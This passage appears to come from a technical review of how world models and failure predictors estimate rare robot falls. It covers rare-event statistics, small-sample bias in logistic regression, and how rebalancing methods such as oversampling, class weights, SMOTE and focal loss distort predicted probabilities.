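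The effect of stopping early depends on where training starts. A logistic output usually starts near 0.5, which amounts to predicting 500,000 falls in the log. After 10,000 updates of plain gradient descent on the intercept alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, the model still predicts about 1,000 falls. Hafner and colleagues initialize the output weights of their reward predictor to zero, so it predicts no reward at first. A cost predictor built the same way would start by predicting too few failures, while the termination predictor next to it starts by predicting too many. Engineers can avoid the initial error by setting the starting intercept to match the base rate, about −9.9 for the robot, but the model still needs time to learn which steps are dangerous.

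The cost model in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned slowly. In a simulated maze, it identified only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states after a 30,000-step warm-up, and it reached competent performance after about 500,000 training steps. The system kept gathering experience, so the improvement may come from new data as well as longer training.

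### Competition inside a shared model

In a Dreamer-style world model, the layers that predict failure take as input a compressed code that the model also uses to reconstruct the observations. If the code leaves out the sign of an approaching fall, training those layers further cannot recover it. At best, they can predict the average risk of all the states that share a code.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, measured the imbalance for rewards in DreamerV2. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the observation loss, because the observation loss sums errors over every pixel and colour channel, while the reward is a single number. They then trained the model on a fixed set of recordings in which a robot pulls a lever. With equal weights on the two losses, the model falsely associated the arm's movement with the lever's, and it predicted wrong rewards when the arm moved but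 the lever did not. Multiplying the reward loss by 100 corrected these predictions in the example shown. Removing the observation loss gave poor results, so the reward alone was not enough to learn a good code.

Rare terminations have less effect on the total loss than those rewards do. On the robot's log, a predictor that always gives the base rate has an average cross-entropy of about 0.0005 per step, so predicting every fall perfectly could reduce the total loss by at most that much. Raising the weight of the whole termination loss can keep the relevant information in the code. This differs from giving extra weight to failure steps alone, which also changes the predicted probabilities.

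A model can retain all the information it needs to predict reward and still lose information needed for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that two histories may be equivalent for reward prediction but differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions. Shmueli and Shperberg add a cost predictor to their model partly because training would not otherwise push the model's code to represent cost. In simulated StarCraft battles, where the cost is the loss of a unit, a team had less than half as many casualties when it used the predicted costs as when it ignored them.

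### Failures missing from the observations or the log

Some failures have no visible warning. In the earth-moving task used by Lee and colleagues, the camera does not clearly show when the rocks first touch the truck, and even a person would find it hard to name the exact step. A worn joint that no sensor measures would cause the same difficulty for a walking robot. The best predictor then gives every robot with the same readings the same average hazard. That average can be right at each step, but multiplying the resulting survival probabilities over an episode overestimates failures, as in the earlier example that mixed safe and risky episodes.

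If the log contains no failures, the total-count result still applies, and the fitted total is zero. Shmueli and Shperberg illustrate this with a two-action example. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The reward predictor is exact, but the cost predictor has no example of the unsafe event and outputs 0 for both actions. A policy trained inside the model picks the unsafe action however heavily the engineers penalise cost, because the penalty is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0. Real-world trials would reveal the violations but not which action caused them. A fixed log doesn't allow such trials.

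Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a similar failure in the Robotic World Model, the learned simulator that Li, Krause and Hutter used for their four-legged robot. The released recording has 10,000 steps of simulated walking and no falls. Singh retrained the simulator on this recording, trained policies inside it and tested them in a separate physics simulator. The policies fell in all 80 test episodes, but at most 0.2 per cent of their episodes in the learned simulator ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the termination predictor the true history of movements, it recognised between 0 and 12 per cent of real falls within the last 0.2 seconds. The version that Li, Krause and Hutter released, which they had trained on other data, also missed all eight of its own policy's falls in this test.

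The training procedure added another weakness. The network that predicts the robot's movements trains on its own eight-step predictions, but the network that predicts the end of an episode trains only on recorded states. During a rollout, this second network receives predicted states, which contain prediction errors that were absent from its training data.

More data did not fix the problem by itself. Singh generated six million steps in the physics simulator, using several policies as well as random motion, and trained a new model on them that predicted far too many falls. The original researchers' policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulator but in 15.5 per cent of episodes in the new model. Doubling the training time raised this to 26.6 per cent. Singh attributed part of the error to poor scaling of the state variables and to training that covered only a tenth to a fifth of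 the data, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger log could achieve.

A model can also begin to miss episode endings because the policy moves away from the model's training data. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared two world models in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simple science tasks. One model continued to learn as the policy changed, and it predicted 73 to 75 per cent of the steps that ended an episode. The other stayed fixed, as a model trained on a log would, and predicted only about half. Each model was tested on the states that its own policy visited, so the comparison is not exact, and not all the endings were failures. The share of ordinary observations that the fixed model predicted exactly also fell, from 81 to 68 per cent.

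## How many recorded failures are enough?

The 50 falls in the robot's log limit what a model can learn from it, however many safe steps surround them. If k independent failures occur in n trials and failures are rare, the standard error of the estimated rate $\hat p = k/n$, relative to the rate itself, is

$$\frac{1}{\hat p}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The relative standard error of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of recorded failures, not the size of the log. It is about 20 per cent with 25 failures and 10 per cent with 100, whether the log has ten thousand steps or ten billion.

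| Independent failures | Relative standard error | 95% range for the true rate, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.32 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 14% | 0.74 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.1 |

The robot fell in 4.9 per cent of its walks, so its true fall rate is probably between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. Halving the width of that range would take 200 falls, or about three million more steps.

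A log without failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the probability of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound. After 60 walks without a fall, the bound is 5 per cent, which is no better than the robot's actual fall rate. Showing that a policy falls in fewer than one walk in 10,000 would take about 30,000 walks without a fall.

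### Why more safe steps hardly help

A cost or termination predictor needs more than the overall rate, because it has to learn which states are dangerous. Suppose engineers compare the average torso tilt in n₁ steps that end in a fall with the average in n₀ safe steps. If tilt has variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the difference between the averages is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right).$$

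For the robot, the first term in the brackets is 0.02 and the second is 0.000001. Another billion safe steps would not change the first term.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, illustrate this with 100 events and a feature whose average is 0.2 standard deviations higher when the event occurs. As they enlarged the sample from 200 to 2,000 without adding events, the chance of detecting the difference levelled off well below 100 per cent. By the formula above, a standard test detects it about 29 per cent of the time with 100 non-events and 50 per cent with 1,900. Adding more non-events could not raise this above about 52 per cent.

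Wang proved the corresponding theorem for logistic regression. Let θ contain the intercept α and the feature weights β. As the log grows and failures become rarer,

$$\sqrt{n_1}\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\longrightarrow N(0,V),$$

where V does not depend on the size of the log. The typical error in the weights therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of failures. The reason is that a step with failure probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to p when failures are rare. Summed over the log, this comes to roughly the number of failures.

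The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The steps are independent of one another.
- The logistic formula is correct.
- The failure rate approaches zero as the log grows, but the number of failures still grows without limit.
- The weights β stay fixed while α falls, so failure remains unlikely in every state.
- Extreme feature values are very rare, and no feature is a combination of the others.

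The fourth assumption is doubtful for a robot. It holds in Wang's example of phoning while driving, which raises the risk of a crash but leaves it low. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives COVID-19 as a counterexample, since infection is rare in the population but likely for someone who lives with an infected person. Similarly, a robot's falls may be rare overall but likely once it has tilted past the point of recovery. The theorem is therefore better suited to early signs of danger than to the last steps before a fall.

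In Wang's simulations, the typical error in the feature's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.08 when the data grew from 1,000 to a million records and the average number of events rose from 20 to 160. This roughly threefold drop is close to the square root of the eightfold growth in events. If the error had instead shrunk with the square root of the number of records, it would have fallen about 32-fold.

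### Discarding safe steps and copying failures

If safe steps add so little, engineers can discard most of them when training the failure predictor. In the tilt comparison with n₁ falls, keeping only n₀ safe steps multiplies the variance by about 1 + n₁/n₀ compared with keeping them all. With 50 falls, keeping 50 safe steps doubles the variance, keeping 250 raises it by 20 per cent, and keeping 5,000 raises it by 1 per cent.

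Wang's second result extends this to logistic regression. If the analysis corrects for the sampling and the randomly kept safe cases still far outnumber the failures, the asymptotic variance is the same as with the full data. In a simulation with 100,000 records and about 400 events, keeping roughly one non-event per event clearly increased the error. Keeping more than a tenth of the non-events, or about 25 per event, worked almost as well as keeping them all. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, caution that more safe cases can still reduce the error, although they don't change the rate at which it shrinks. The next-state model also needs the safe steps because it has to learn ordinary walking.

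Copying failures adds no information and can lose some. Wang analysed a scheme that adds a random number of copies of each failure, λ on average, and then reweights the data to compensate. The variance of the estimated weights is multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+\lambda)^2+\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

The loss is greatest at λ = 1, where the variance rises by 25 per cent, as much as it would if 10 of the 50 falls were missing from the robot's log. The loss arises because some failures, by chance, get more copies than others. Copying every failure the same number of times and then reweighting would reproduce the original fit exactly, but would take more computation.

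### Many falls with one cause

These calculations treat failures as independent, but many recorded failures are related. A car that crosses a lane marking and stays over it for 40 steps produces 40 positive labels from one event. Safe steps are related too. A robot's posture at one step largely determines its posture at the next, so a thousand steps across one wet floor are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

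The robot can fall only once per walk, which rules out repeated labels, but different walks can share a cause. Suppose cause j produced $m_j$ failures and the causes arose independently. For estimating the overall rate, the failures are then worth about

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j m_j\big)^2}{\sum_j m_j^2}$$

independent ones. If one loose floor tile caused 30 of the robot's falls and the other 20 had separate causes, the 50 falls are worth only 2.7, and the relative standard error is about 60 per cent instead of 14. The 30 falls show in detail how the robot fails on a loose tile, but they say almost nothing about an overheating motor.

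Rare conditions have the same problem. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression*, proved that the error in the estimated weight of a rare yes-or-no feature shrinks with the square root of the number of records that show the feature. If failures are also rare, the number of failures among those records limits the accuracy. Suppose the robot took 1,000 of its million steps on a wet floor and fell on two of them. Even if those steps were independent, the risk per wet step could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 in 1,000. Discarding safe steps at random can also remove the condition from the training data. A sample of 1,000 safe steps would include no wet-floor steps about 37 per cent of the time.

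### Bias in small samples

Logistic regression is also biased when there are few failures. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* (Williams, 2018) repeats the statistician Paul Allison's rule of thumb that 20 events are too few in 1,000 cases and may still be too few in 100,000, while 200 events in 10,000 cases may be enough.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, trace the bias to the mildest failures. The smallest tilt among five recorded falls is almost always larger than the smallest tilt at which the robot can fall. Safe steps are so numerous that the log shows their full range, including the steepest tilts from which the robot recovered. The fitted boundary between safe and dangerous tilts therefore lies too far towards the dangerous side, and the model underestimates the risk at moderate tilts. For a model with one feature whose weight is known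 to be 1, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the intercept as

$$E(\hat\alpha-\alpha)\approx\frac{\bar p-0.5}{n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}\approx-\frac{1}{2n_1},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average failure probability. This lowers the predicted odds of a fall by about 1 per cent with 50 falls and 10 per cent with five.

They identify a second source of underestimation in the usual practice of treating the fitted weights as exact. For rare events, the probability rises faster for an upward error in the log-odds than it drops for an equal downward error. Averaging over all plausible weights therefore gives a higher probability than using the best estimate alone. King and Zeng first correct the bias in the weights and then add

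$$C=(0.5-p)\,p\,(1-p)\,x^\top V_\theta\,x$$

to each prediction p, where x holds the features, with a 1 for the intercept, and $V_\theta$ is the estimated variance matrix of the weights. If p is 0.001 and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.5, this raises the prediction by about 12 per cent.

Without a correction, the predictions still sum to the right total over the log, as shown earlier, but individual predictions are wrong. In King and Zeng's simulations, when the intercept was too low, the slope was too steep. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, found the same pattern in simulations with ten features, where predictions were too low for low risks and too high for high risks. With 3,000 records, about 30 events and fairly weak effects, differences in the predicted log-odds were about twice as large as they should have been.

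King and Zeng's correction upsets this balance. In the same simulations, it overestimated the average event rate by 36 per cent, and its predictions had the largest error of all the methods in almost every setting. King and Zeng had found that their correction reduced the error, but they used one feature and compared methods at chosen values of it, with the largest gains at high-risk values. Puhr and colleagues averaged over all records, most of them low-risk. Their comparison is more relevant to a safety estimate that adds up hazards over thousands of ordinary steps.

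### The Firth method and perfect separation

The Firth method, a widely used alternative, removes most of the small-sample bias in the weights by adding a penalty to the fit. With a single yes-or-no feature, this means adding half a case to each of the four combinations of feature and outcome. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 5 events among 100 cases without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 cases with it.

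| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| Firth with refitted intercept | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Firth with a marker for the added cases | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

Half of the added cases are events, so the method overestimates the average probability of an event when events are rare. With q features, it adds the equivalent of (q + 1)/2 events. For ten features and the robot's 50 falls, that is 5.5 extra falls, or 11 per cent more than were recorded. Puhr and colleagues propose the two fixes in the table, both of which restore the correct average. One refits only the intercept, and the other adds a feature that distinguishes the artificial cases from the real ones.

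Their simulations also included ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights. It usually had the smallest error in predicted probabilities, but it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, as in the earlier example of the stumbling steps.

The Firth method is most useful when a few failures are perfectly separable from the safe steps. Suppose a log has only three falls, all at tilts above 0.19, and every safe step has a smaller tilt. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution. The weight on tilt keeps growing during training, and the predictions approach 1 above the boundary and 0 below it. Yet three falls out of three are compatible with any risk above about 37 per cent. If the feature is whether the tilt exceeds 0.19, the Firth method keeps the weights finite and estimates the risk above that tilt as 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent, though three falls are too few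 to show whether this estimate is accurate.

Separation becomes more likely as features are added. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 cases with 4,000 features, 15 per cent of them in the rare class. A linear classifier separated the training data perfectly, but the two classes overlapped in new data. The classifier had pushed more than half of the rare training cases to the edge of the gap between the classes, so accuracy on new cases fell more for the rare class than for the common one. The same distortion appeared in classifiers trained on features from image and text neural networks. A failure predictor can therefore classify all 50 falls in its log correctly and still miss many new ones.

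### What carries over to neural networks

The dependence on the number of failures applies to neural networks better than the exact formulas do. Wang and colleagues extended the square-root result to smooth models of the log-odds, including neural networks. Their proof assumes that the model has the correct form, that the data determine its weights uniquely, and that the number of weights stays fixed as failures accumulate. A network with a million weights trained on 50 falls is far from meeting those conditions.

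*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) gives a bound that does not assume the model is correct. It applies to the error when failures and safe cases count equally, and it shrinks as 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Earlier bounds shrank as 1/(p√n). For the robot, ignoring constants, the older expression equals 20, which is useless for an error that cannot exceed 1, and the newer one equals 0.14. However, the newer bound also grows with the square root of the model's complexity, so it guarantees little for a large network trained on 50 falls.

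The bias corrections transfer less well to neural networks. King and Zeng expected larger biases in models with many parameters, such as neural networks, but Lyu and colleagues note that classical corrections often fail when there are about as many features as cases. In *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification*, Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues (2021) applied a simplified Firth penalty to image classifiers built on network features, which typically raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. This penalty pulls every prediction towards equal class probabilities, which for a fall predictor means 50 per cent. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a model that outputs the same probability at every step would put the chance of a fall at about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20,000.

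Unlike a separate failure predictor, a world model can learn its internal representation from every step. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) compares the training signal from diagnosis labels with that from next-state prediction in a model of patient records, where a diagnosis has a probability of about 0.009 per week. On the paper's measure, the labels supply at most about 1 per cent of the signal available to the shared representation, and next-state prediction supplies most of the rest. If that representation happens to capture what precedes a fall, only the last layer has to be learned from the 50 falls.

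A model can predict ordinary behaviour accurately and still get the failure rate wrong. *Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (2026) tested neural networks that predict how a beam bends under random conditions, including how often the bending exceeds a limit. The true exceedance rate was 1.1 per cent. As the training set grew from 500 to 9,000 examples, the error in the predicted rate fell more slowly and less regularly than the error in the beam's shape. With 4,500 examples, the best network had a shape error of 0.4 per cent, but its exceedance rate was off by 0.2 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the true value.

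## Does it help to oversample failures or give them more weight?

Only about one in 20 training batches of 1,024 randomly chosen steps from the walking robot's log contains a fall. Engineers therefore often rebalance the training data by sampling failures more often or giving them more weight in the loss. Rebalancing adds no new failures to the log, but it changes the model's predicted probabilities, often by a factor of a hundred or more.

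### Five methods and their effect on the loss

| Method | What engineers change | Effect on the cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | Keep only a random fraction s of the safe steps | The safe steps' share shrinks to s times its former size, on average |
| Random oversampling | Draw failure steps repeatedly until there are w times as many | The failures' share grows w-fold, on average |
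| Class weights | Multiply the loss of each failure step by w | The failures' share grows exactly w-fold |
| SMOTE | Add artificial failure steps that lie between recorded ones | The loss gains failure terms for states that are not in the log |
| Focal loss | Shrink the loss of every step that the model already predicts well | The size of each term depends on the current prediction |

Many engineers aim for full balance, where failures and safe steps have equal total weight. On the robot's log, this requires s = 1/20,000 or w = 20,000.

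Oversampling and class weights have the same effect on average, but they spread it differently across batches. With a class weight of 20,000, most batches contain no falls, and the few that do produce very large updates. Oversampling spreads copies of the falls over all batches. Undersampling saves computation and, as Wang's results showed, loses little accuracy if enough safe steps remain for each failure.

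SMOTE stands for synthetic minority oversampling technique. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe the procedure. It takes a recorded failure x_i, picks another failure x_j from its nearest neighbours (usually the nearest five), and creates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i),$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The new examples are more varied than copies, but their labels can be wrong. Suppose the robot fell forwards 47 times and backwards three times. Each backward fall has only two backward neighbours, so the other three of its five neighbours are forward falls. A point halfway between a backward and a forward fall may be an upright posture, and SMOTE would label it as a fall.

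### How a hazard of 0.1 per cent becomes 9 per cent

Let q be the true probability of a failure in some state and p the model's output. With a weight of w on failures, the expected cross-entropy in that state is

$$-\,w\,q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=w\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The prediction that minimizes the weighted loss therefore has w times the true odds. The same prediction minimizes weighted squared error, so the result also applies to cost predictors trained with that loss. Keeping a fraction s of the safe steps is equivalent to weighting failures by w = 1/s.

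Suppose engineers keep all the failures but only 1 per cent of the safe steps. This multiplies the odds of failure by about 100, so the model outputs about 9 per cent for a step with a true hazard of 0.001. Over 50 such steps, the true probability of a failure is 4.9 per cent, but the model's estimate is about 99 per cent. Training on equal numbers of failures and safe steps is even worse for the robot. A steady stride with a true hazard of one in a million would get a prediction of about 2 per cent, and nearly every simulated walk of 1,000 steps would end in a fall.

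The distortion leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, because multiplying all odds by the same number never moves one state above another.

### When the correction is exact

To recover the true probability, engineers add the logarithm of the sampling fraction to the predicted log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln s.$$

For s = 0.01, the correction subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds, which turns the 9 per cent back into 0.1 per cent. After oversampling or weighting by w, the correction subtracts ln w. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested a correction of this kind on simulated data and stroke patients, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The corrected predictions were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

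The formula is exact if the chance of keeping a step depends only on its label and the model has learned the rebalanced probabilities correctly. In a correctly specified logistic regression, rebalancing shifts only the intercept, so the correction restores the original model apart from sampling error. A network that has memorised 50 falls and 50 safe steps has not learned those probabilities. Its outputs are close to 0 or 1 because of memorisation rather than the sampling fraction, so a constant shift cannot correct them.

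World models often break the first condition because they train on short sequences instead of single steps. Suppose engineers sample each sequence with a fall 100 times as often as each sequence without one, similar to what Lee and colleagues tried for rare rewards. This also oversamples the safe steps just before each fall, because they are in the same sequences. For example, after a stumble, a robot might fall at the next step with probability 0.1, fall later in the same sequence with probability 0.6, and recover with probability 0.3. After oversampling, the odds of a fall at the next step are 10 to 60.3, so the model outputs 14 per cent. Subtracting ln 100 from the log-odds would reduce this to 0.17 per cent, although the true probability is 10 per cent.

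A safer method is to multiply the loss of every step in an oversampled sequence by 1/100. Each fall then appears in training more often but has less effect each time, so the best prediction is again the true probability.

SMOTE also breaks the first condition, because it changes which states appear among the failures as well as how many failures there are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the odds correction on boosted decision trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The correction did not significantly change the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Learning a new mapping from predictions to probabilities on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026.

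### Is the output of focal loss a probability?

Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples, whatever their label:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-\,y\,(1-p)^{\kappa}\ln p-(1-y)\,p^{\kappa}\ln(1-p).$$

With κ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy, while κ = 2 almost removes safe steps that the model already predicts confidently. For example, if the model predicts a fall with probability 0.001, the loss is a millionth of its cross-entropy value when the step is safe and 99.8 per cent of it when the robot falls.

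Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that, for every κ above zero, the prediction that minimises this loss differs from the true probability. With two classes, the best prediction is closer to one half than the true probability is, unless the true probability is 0, 1 or exactly one half. The predicted probability of a rare failure is therefore too high. The table compares it with the output after keeping 1 per cent of the safe steps.

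| True hazard | Output after keeping 1% of safe steps | Output with focal loss, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (the robot's average) | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

Focal loss distorts the smallest hazards most. When the true hazard is 0.1 per cent per step, the output of a model trained with focal loss implies a failure probability of about 98 per cent over 50 steps.

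Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived a formula that recovers the true probability without additional data. With two classes it is

$$q=\frac{h(p)}{h(p)+h(1-p)},\qquad h(v)=\frac{v}{(1-v)^{\kappa}-\kappa(1-v)^{\kappa-1}v\ln v}.$$

For κ = 2 and small p, q is roughly 3p³, so the recovered hazard is sensitive to errors in the network's output. If p is 10 per cent too high, the recovered hazard is about 33 per cent too high.

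The formula also assumes that training has found the minimum of the expected loss. In tests on two image datasets with ordinary training, the formula greatly improved calibration on one and worsened it on the other. It was less effective with larger networks and less training data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that networks fitted too closely to their training labels become overconfident, which can partly offset focal loss's tendency to push predicted probabilities towards one half. This may also explain why earlier researchers found that focal loss improved calibration. The size of this offset depends on the network and the dataset, so engineers can't rely on it for a predictor trained on 50 falls.

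### Evidence from clinical prediction

The most systematic tests of rebalancing come from medicine, where doctors need accurate risk estimates for uncommon outcomes. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 features, and events in 1, 10 or 30 per cent of patients. In each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regressions with and without a ridge penalty, and tested them on 100,000 new cases.

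They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher prediction than a random patient without it. The median AUC without rebalancing was always at least as high as with undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare.

Rebalancing helped the models detect events at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. When 1 per cent of patients had events, the median model trained on the original data detected none of them at this cut-off. Lowering the cut-off instead had a similar effect. In data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant, logistic regression trained on the original data detected 31 per cent of the malignant tumours at a cut-off of 0.5. Either rebalancing or lowering the cut-off raised this to between 69 and 75 per cent, and both produced more false alarms.

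The same study measured the calibration intercept, the number added to all log-odds to correct the predictions on average. According to the odds formula, the intercept after full balancing should be ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the event rate. The next table compares this value with the measured intercepts, including those of two models from a later study.

| Data and model | Event rate | Predicted intercept | Measured after rebalancing |
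|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Goorbergh and colleagues, simulations | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| The same simulations | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| The same study, ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
| Andersen and colleagues, neural network for diabetes | 14% | −1.8 | −1.5 to −1.8 |
| The same study, boosted trees for undiagnosed diabetes | 4% | −3.2 | −1.8 to −3.4 |

The shifts in log-odds agree closely with the formula except for SMOTE on the boosted trees, which produced the −1.8 in the last row. The neural network is most like the predictors in a world model, and undersampling shifted its log-odds almost exactly as the formula predicts.

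*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model trained on original data and on versions resampled to contain equal numbers of patients with and without the event. It used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9 to 34.9 per cent. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

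One result in favour of rebalancing is that undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91. However, it also raised the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.016 to 0.118. Predicting the base rate of 1.85 per cent for every measurement would have scored 0.018, so the model that ranked cases best gave far worse probabilities than this constant prediction.

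The effect of rebalancing on ranking depends on the type of model. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 combinations of data treatment and algorithm in 18 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 datasets for each. In one scenario, where 2 per cent of cases were events and the training data contained about 36 events, undersampling raised the AUC of a support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of a random forest from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered that of boosted trees from 0.82 to 0.79. Logistic regression on the original data reached 0.84, so the support vector machine and random forest improved only enough to roughly match a simpler model.

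Carriero and colleagues then shifted all log-odds by a constant to correct the average prediction. This shift, the same type of repair as the sampling correction, did not always restore calibration. Boosted trees trained on oversampled data still gave predictions that were far too extreme. Their log-odds needed to be multiplied by about 0.25, compared with 0.84 without oversampling. After the shift, rebalanced models were better calibrated than the originals in only a few cases, all involving support vector machines or random forests.

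Class weights harmed calibration less than undersampling did in Liu's experiments on tree models. The average calibration gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights and 0.186 with undersampling. A likely reason is that many fully grown trees end in groups containing only one class, and weighting does not change the proportions within such a group. Nothing similar limits the effect of weighting on the probabilities a neural network predicts.

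On Liu's rarest outcome, with only 34 positive cases, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a control model trained on equally few cases did just as badly. But the control data were also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the shift in odds.

None of these studies tested a robot or a vehicle. The clinical event rates were all at least 1 per cent, which is about 200 times the robot's rate per step, and the studies scored single predictions rather than products of a thousand predictions. The odds formula is the same in every field, so rebalancing should bias the probabilities for robots and vehicles too. The ranking results are less certain to apply, because a world model learns its own features from images or sensor readings, and rebalancing can affect which features it learns.

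### Weighting unsafe steps in a control task

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a cost predictor to DreamerV3 and used it to train policies that avoid hazards. In two simulated navigation tasks, they varied the weight of unsafe steps in the cost predictor's loss. They report that a higher weight might help reduce violations, and suggest that it speeds up learning by countering the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps. They recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

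This is weak evidence that weighting makes the cost predictor more accurate, because the ablation measured the cost of the resulting policy. That cost could have fallen because the predictor learned to recognise hazards sooner, or because it overestimated their probability and made the policy more cautious. The system also gathered new experience as it trained, which a fixed log does not allow.

Overestimated costs can also make a policy too cautious to be useful. One version of SafeDreamer plans by simulating action sequences and scaling the predicted cost of each to the length of a full episode. In tasks with camera input, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2 per episode instead of 0 because their cost models could predict small positive costs even in completely safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might have found no acceptable plan.

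Weighting would make this problem worse. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 2 allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step. A plan with a true cost of 0.0001 per step easily meets that limit, but a weight of 100 on unsafe steps would raise the prediction to about 0.01, and the planner would count the plan as unsafe. If too few plans meet the limit, SafeDreamer looks for those with the lowest predicted cost, and the inflated predictions can still help compare them.

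### Training a policy or estimating its risk

Whether weighting helps depends on what the predictions are for. Many methods train a policy to maximise reward minus λ times the predicted risk of failure, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When that risk is small, weighting failures by w changes this objective in nearly the same way as multiplying λ by w. Engineers who only want a more cautious policy can therefore raise λ instead of weighting failures, which would distort the predictions.

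Unlike a larger λ, weighting can also help the world model's internal code retain signs of an approaching fall. Training two output layers on the same code can provide this benefit without distorting the estimate. The first layer's loss gives failures extra weight and helps shape the code. The second layer is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, without changing the code, and supplies the probabilities for rollouts. The second layer's predictions still need checking, because the code may be overfitted to the 50 falls.

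A safety estimate needs undistorted values from both the cost predictor and the termination predictor. Giving failures extra weight in only the cost predictor makes the estimated risk too high, while doing so in only the termination predictor makes it too low. For example, with a constant hazard of 0.001 per step over at most 1,000 steps, 63 per cent of episodes end in a fall. If engineers weight failures by 100 in the cost predictor only, the expected cost is about 58 falls per episode, although the robot can fall only once. If they apply that weight in the termination predictor only, the average rollout ends after 11 steps, and the estimated share of episodes with a fall is only 1.1 per cent, even though the cost predictor is correct.

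## What can the steps before a failure teach?

The log records the steps that led up to the 50 falls as well as the falls themselves. A fall often follows a sequence of more common events. For example, a foot slips, the next step fails to correct the lean, and the torso tilts too far to recover. A log with few complete sequences may still contain hundreds of examples of each event.

### Three stages of one in ten

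Suppose a robot falls only if three events happen in turn, each with probability 0.1 once the previous one has happened. The probability of a fall is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000 episodes. An engineer who counts falls in 3,000 episodes expects to find three, so the estimated probability of a fall has a relative standard error of 58 per cent.

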